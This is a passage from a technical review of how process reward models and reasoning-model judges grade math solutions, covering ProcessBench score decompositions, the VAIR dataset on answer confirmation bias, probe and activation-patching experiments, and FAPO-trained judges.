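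One can't simply add up the contributions of labels, reasoning and size, because F1 is a harmonic mean and the value of one improvement depends on the others. On OlympiadBench, the Monte Carlo PRM found 12.7% of first errors and passed 41.3% of correct solutions. Raising the share of correct solutions passed to the 97.1% achieved with the judging model's labels would increase its F1 by only three points, from 19.4 to 22.5. If the PRM already found 80.2% of first errors, as o1-mini does, the same change would increase F1 by 33 points, from 54.5 to 87.8.

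The gap between the Monte Carlo PRM and o1-mini can be split by adding human labels first and written reasoning second. Human labels raise the score from 40.1 to 56.5, and written reasoning with those labels raises it to R-PRM's 70.4. That leaves 17.5 points for o1-mini's longer reasoning, greater ability and perhaps greater size. In this order, labels account for 34% of the gap, R-PRM's reasoning for 29%, and everything else for 37%. Adding the reasoning first would require a version of R-PRM trained on the same 860,000 Monte Carlo solutions, which nobody appears to have published. Xiong and colleagues' judge can't substitute for it because they used other solutions. A full decomposition would also require varying o1-mini's training, which only OpenAI could do.

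The answer also depends on the reasoning model used for comparison. With one review per solution, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scores 14 points higher than the Monte Carlo PRM. Human labels raise that PRM's score by 16 points, so better labels are enough to close the single-review gap at seven billion parameters. Against o1-mini, Monte Carlo labels cause an estimated tenth to a third of the average gap, and probably a quarter to a half of the gap on Olympiad problems. On GSM8K the estimate is zero or less, because the Monte Carlo PRM did better there than the PRMs trained on human labels or the judging model's labels.

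## Reasoning models' own bias toward correct answers

A reasoning model could score high on ProcessBench even if the final answer biases its judgment. Of the 759 flawed Omni-MATH solutions, 500 end in a wrong answer and 259 in a right one. o1-mini found the first error in about 568 of them. It could have reached that total by finding the first error in all 500 solutions with wrong answers but in only 68 (26%) of those with right answers.

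In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, Sun and colleagues looked for this kind of leniency directly and found that reasoning models often give full marks to a solution with flawed reasoning if its answer is right. They attribute this to "answer confirmation bias", in which the model works out the answer itself, finds that the solution's answer matches, and then overlooks or excuses faults in the steps.

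### Broken reasoning with the answer left intact

Their dataset is called VAIR, for Valid-Answer-Invalid-Reasoning. It contains 1,001 solutions to problems from GSM8K, MATH and the matching parts of ProcessBench. The researchers started from sound solutions, broke the reasoning in one of four ways, and checked the results by hand:

- Missing premise (258 solutions): they deleted a fact from the problem, so the solution uses a number that the problem no longer gives.
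- Shuffled reasoning (259): they put the steps in random order.
- Missing reasoning (228): they removed a step that the solution needs.
- Circular reasoning (256): Gemini 3 Flash rewrote the solution to assert the answer in academic-sounding language without deriving it.

Two control sets use 861 of the original problems. One pairs them with sound solutions, and the other pairs them with solutions by Gemini 3 Flash that contain a mistake and end in a wrong answer. A judge could do well on both sets by checking only the final answer.

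Nine reasoning models graded the solutions from 0 to 3 at high reasoning effort, using a rubric and six graded examples. A 3 counts as passing the solution, and any lower grade as rejecting it. The table includes five of these models and two other kinds of judge.

| Judge | VAIR solutions rejected | Sound solutions passed | Wrong-answer solutions rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 83.4% | at least 90.5% | at least 97.4% |
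| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.9% | at least 90.5% | 99.9% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 53.7% | at least 90.5% | at least 97.4% |
| GPT-5 | 51.6% | at least 90.5% | at least 97.4% |
| o1 | 25.2% | at least 90.5% | at least 97.4% |
| People, grade-school problems only | 74.5% | 83.1% | 80.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 67.8% | 79.3% | 93.8% |

The other four models, including GPT-6 Astra, scored between GPT-5 and Claude Fable 5 on VAIR. All nine models solved at least 94.7% of the original problems, so the mathematics was not too hard for them.

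The models caught most of the circular solutions, but many struggled with shuffled steps, and all did poorly when a step was missing. Unclear instructions can't fully explain the failures on shuffled steps, because one of the six graded examples is a shuffled solution that gets a 1. No example loses marks for a missing step, although the rubric lists logical leaps among the faults.

### How people compare

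Sun and colleagues also recruited 195 adults in the United States, who each attempted three problems and graded nine solutions with the same rubric. They solved 80.8% of the problems correctly and rejected 74.5% of the VAIR solutions, a difference of about six percentage points, compared with more than 40 for GPT-5. People spent less time grading than solving, whereas the models wrote more when grading VAIR solutions than when solving problems.

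The comparison somewhat overstates people's advantage. People graded only solutions to GSM8K problems, while the models also graded solutions to MATH problems, where the models did worse. People also rejected 17% of sound solutions, while no model rejected more than 9.5%. Averaging the share of VAIR solutions rejected with the share of sound solutions passed gives 79% for people and between 71% and 74% for GPT-5, so people's lead over GPT-5 shrinks from 23 points to between 5 and 8. People were also close to chance on missing steps.

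### Does the right answer cause the leniency?

The models' written reviews show most directly what went wrong. In one shuffled solution, Jake is watching a 52-hour show and has 19 hours left for Friday. GPT-5.4 noted that 19 was correct, recalculated each day's hours, and passed the solution because the order was merely "not ideal". Another solution is about a 60-mile bike trip with one stop after 20 miles and a second stop 15 miles before the end. It subtracts 20 from 60 to get 40, then gives the distance between the stops as 25 miles without subtracting the 15. DeepSeek R1 pointed out the gap, assumed that the student had done the subtraction mentally, and gave full marks.

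To find out how common this is, Sun and colleagues had Claude Haiku 5.5 classify the reviews by whether the model solved the problem first or traced the solution's steps, and by whether it missed, excused or penalised the flaw. Models often solved the problem first, and often missed or excused the flaws in VAIR solutions. The excuses largely disappeared when the answer was wrong.

These classifications are rough. On 100 reviews that the researchers also labelled by hand, Haiku agreed with them 73 times about whether the model had solved the problem first. Labelling every review as step tracing would have matched the hand labels 62 times. Haiku labelled 47 of the reviews as solving first, while the researchers labelled 38 that way. Haiku's instructions defined that category partly by the model glossing over the student's steps, so the category includes some of the failure it is meant to explain.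 For closed models that hide their full reasoning, Haiku had only a summary.

The team then examined the internal activations of four open models: gpt-oss-20B and three Qwen3 models with 0.6, 4 and 235 billion parameters. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts a property of the text from a model's activations, to tell sound solutions from flawed ones. They trained it on sound solutions that the model had passed and flawed solutions that it had rejected. For gpt-oss-20B, the probe was right about 89% of the time on new cases of these two kinds, but less than half the time on flawed solutions that the model had passed. A second set of probes tracked the model as it wrote its reviews of those flawed solutions, and the estimated probability that the solution was sound rose from about 0.5 to more than 0.8.

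Sun and colleagues interpret this as the right answer gradually overriding the model's internal representation of bad reasoning. But the probe was trained only on cases where the model's verdict was correct, so it may have learned to predict the verdict instead of the quality of the reasoning. If so, it would rate the missed solutions as sound because the model was about to pass them, and the rising estimate would only reflect the model's progress toward that verdict.

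A probe trained on all the cases, including those the model missed, is more informative. gpt-oss-20B rejected 22.8% of the shuffled solutions, while the probe classified 84.0% of them correctly. So in roughly 60% of shuffled solutions, the activations contained a sign of the flaw but the model accepted the solution anyway. The model may have detected the disorder but treated it as harmless. For missing premises, the probe did no better than the model (66.4% against 68.2%), which suggests that the model often didn't detect the flaw.

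### Patching in a wrong answer

Probes show only a correlation, so the researchers also intervened in the models. They took flawed solutions that a model had judged correct and copied each one, increasing the answer by one. They ran the model on the copy, saved its activations at the position of the answer, and inserted them while the model read the original. The model then processed the right answer with the activations of a wrong one. The table gives the share of verdicts that flipped from correct to incorrect.

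| Model | Wrong answer written in the text | Activations replaced in every layer | Activations replaced in one layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20B | 69.8% | 55.6% | 14.2% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 80.5% | 80.5% | 47.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 50.5% | 52.2% | 27.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 87.3% | 85.6% | 44.1% |

Replacing the activations in every layer flipped between 52% and 86% of the verdicts, with no significant difference between kinds of flaw. This is good evidence that the answer affects the verdict, because the reasoning stayed the same.

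This is weaker evidence that a right answer keeps the models from noticing flaws in the reasoning. A wrong final answer is itself an error, so a careful grader who saw nothing wrong with the steps would also change the verdict. In one of the printed examples, gpt-oss-20B rejects a patched solution because a coefficient is 22 instead of 21, but doesn't object to the circular argument that produced it. Asking the models which step was wrong, or removing the answer, would help distinguish the two explanations.

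Qwen3-4B still passed about half of these solutions when the text contained a wrong answer. It can't have relied on an accurate check of the answer in those cases, so some of its leniency must have another source. Sun and colleagues likewise conclude that a right answer is one of several causes, and that it works together with kinds of flaw that models tend to overlook.

### PRMs on the same solutions

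Sun and colleagues ran three PRMs on VAIR: Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, its 72-billion-parameter version and GenPRM-7B. They also tested Jev, a typed decision model. Typed decision models return a probability for each allowed answer without generating text (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026, *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*). Jev graded each solution as a whole on the 0 to 3 scale, while the two Qwen PRMs rejected a solution if any step scored below 0.5.

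The four judges, which include Jev and the PRMs, rejected between 41.6% and 67.8% of the VAIR solutions. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B had the highest rate, well above o1 and GPT-5, but it also rejected about a fifth of the sound solutions. It caught 91% of the circular solutions but only 49% of those with a missing step.

The right answer probably doesn't explain why this PRM missed errors. The PRM scores each step from the prefix, so an answer that first appears in the last step can't affect the earlier scores. On the wrong-answer control solutions, the average of its lowest score so far fell below 0.5 before the midpoint, typically before the solution had given its answer, so mistakes in the working caused the drop. The PRM's higher detection rate on these solutions, 93.8%, more likely reflects the kind of mistake they contain, since a false calculation is easier to detect than a missing one.

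Sun and colleagues suggest two causes for the PRMs' failures. One is that a PRM gives too little weight to context, so it accepts a step that is true but doesn't follow from what came before. The other is Monte Carlo labelling, because a strong completer can fill a gap or implicitly reorder the steps and still reach the right answer.

The second cause is plausible for PRMs trained only on rollouts. An ideal value model would accept most VAIR solutions of every kind, because a completer can continue from an invented premise as easily as from a real one, and once a circular argument has asserted the right answer, the completer only has to repeat it. But Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B caught nearly all the circular solutions, so it doesn't behave like a value model here. It also didn't learn from rollouts alone, since Zhang and colleagues trained both Qwen PRMs on consensus-filtered labels. Using VAIR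 on a PRM such as Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B would better test the effect of Monte Carlo labels.

### Artificial flaws and natural ones

Some of the VAIR flaws are debatable. The bike-trip solution omits the step 40 − 15 = 25, which many teachers would let a student do mentally. One circular solution says that Jeff, who has 60 vehicles and twice as many cars as trucks, must have 20 trucks. Most of it is invented jargon, but it does state that 20 and its double add up to 60, which amounts to checking the answer. GPT-6 Astra gave it full marks. A model that passes such solutions may be applying a looser standard of proof than the researchers did, without being biased toward correct answers.

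The wrong-answer controls don't settle this, because their flaws, such as arithmetic slips and wrong formulas, differ from those in VAIR. Some controls also have a recognisable style. When Sun and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash imitate the original solutions more closely, Claude Opus 4.7 caught 88.75% of the flawed ones, down from 97.4% in the main test. The other four models in this check caught between 93.75% and 99.6%. These rates are still high, so style explains little of the difference from the VAIR results, but the kind of flaw could explain much more.

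Omitting a step is a clear error where the rules of inference are explicit. *LogicGraph* (2026), a benchmark of logic puzzles, reports a solution that draws a conclusion without citing the rule that permits it. A formal verifier rejected the step, but the language-model judges accepted it, apparently by supplying the missing rule themselves. This is a single example, but it shows the same behaviour in a case with a clear standard of proof.

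The results are more favourable on solutions whose errors arose naturally. *FAPO* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gathers the ProcessBench solutions that reach the right answer into a test called FlawedPositiveBench, where the task is only to judge whether a solution contains a wrong step. The last column of the table is calculated from the reported precision and recall, assuming the test includes all 1,700 right-answer solutions.

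| Judge | Flawed solutions detected | Sound solutions wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 83.5% | 11% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 91.0% | 14% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 97.9% | 19% |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking mode | 90.8% | 7% |
| FAPO-GenRM-4B | 91.4% | 6% |

Qwen3-32B detected nine in ten flawed solutions with few false alarms, even though all the flawed solutions had right answers. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B detected 83.5% of the natural flaws but only 67.8% of the VAIR flaws, so the VAIR flaws appear to be harder to detect or easier to accept. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) also reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed well with human experts, with an F1 of 0.90, on which right-answer solutions rest on false reasoning.

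Ding and colleagues found that several judges in the FAPO test, including Qwen3-4B-Instruct and the larger Qwen PRM, were instead too critical and flagged trivial matters such as an unsimplified fraction.

Detecting a flawed solution is also easier than finding the flaw. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B flagged 83.5% of these solutions but identified the right step in only about 56% of them. VAIR also checks only a judge's grade, not the reason for it, so a judge can get credit for rejecting a solution for the wrong reason. The VAIR scores may therefore overstate how often reasoning models find the flaw, even if some of the flaws are debatable.

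### Where the two biases come from

Sun and colleagues suspect that reasoning models acquire this bias because their training rewards them for right answers and not for checking steps. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) raises the related concern that such training leaves the quality of the reasoning unsupervised. Neither paper tests how training affects a judge. A test would need to compare one model before and after training on final answers, or versions of it trained with different rewards. The large differences between models on VAIR suggest that training matters, and Sun and colleagues speculate that some developers have already found ways to improve their training.

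The *FAPO* experiments provide some indirect evidence. Ding and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards for right answers and used Qwen3-32B to check the reasoning in solutions that reached the right answer. The model solved more problems as training went on, but the share of these solutions with flawed reasoning stayed at around 30%. This shows that rewarding answers alone doesn't necessarily make the reasoning sounder, though the experiments tested how a model writes solutions rather than how it judges them.

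FAPO-GenRM-4B is a judge trained from Qwen3-4B-Instruct. Its reward was 1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one, with a penalty for naming a step far from the labelled error. All the training solutions had right answers, so the model couldn't earn a reward by checking the answer. Training cut the share of sound solutions it wrongly flagged from 19% to 6%, while error detection fell from 97.9% to 91.4%. Its ProcessBench score rose from 77.1 to 83.3. The experiment shows that this kind of training improves a judge, but because the starting model was too strict, it doesn't show whether the training corrects leniency.

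Leniency may also come from familiarity. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that language models tend to accept incorrect solutions that resemble their own reasoning. This can happen even when the final answer is wrong, so a judge can be lenient without having confirmed the answer.

Reasoning models and PRMs trained on Monte Carlo labels can thus make the same mistake for different reasons. The PRM accepts a wrong step because it was trained on labels that count a step as good if a completer can still reach the correct answer from it, and it can do this long before an answer appears. A reasoning model with answer confirmation bias accepts the step because it has identified the final answer as correct. Sun and colleagues describe the PRM's bias as an indirect form of the reasoning model's, but a completer that repairs a gap is only solving the problem, without confirming an answer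 or judging the step.

Hiding the final answer should make a reasoning model less lenient, but it would not change a PRM's scores on earlier steps, so a PRM needs different training labels. Reasoning critics did improve on ProcessBench when they judged each step from its prefix, which hides the answer until the end, though the average scores don't show whether the improvement came from solutions with correct answers.

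The two biases can also reinforce each other when a reasoning model is the judge in consensus filtering. The filter keeps flawed solutions with right answers whenever the judge misses the error, and a judge with answer confirmation bias would miss more errors. The results on natural and artificial flaws suggest that a reasoning judge would remove many solutions with false statements but keep many with missing steps.
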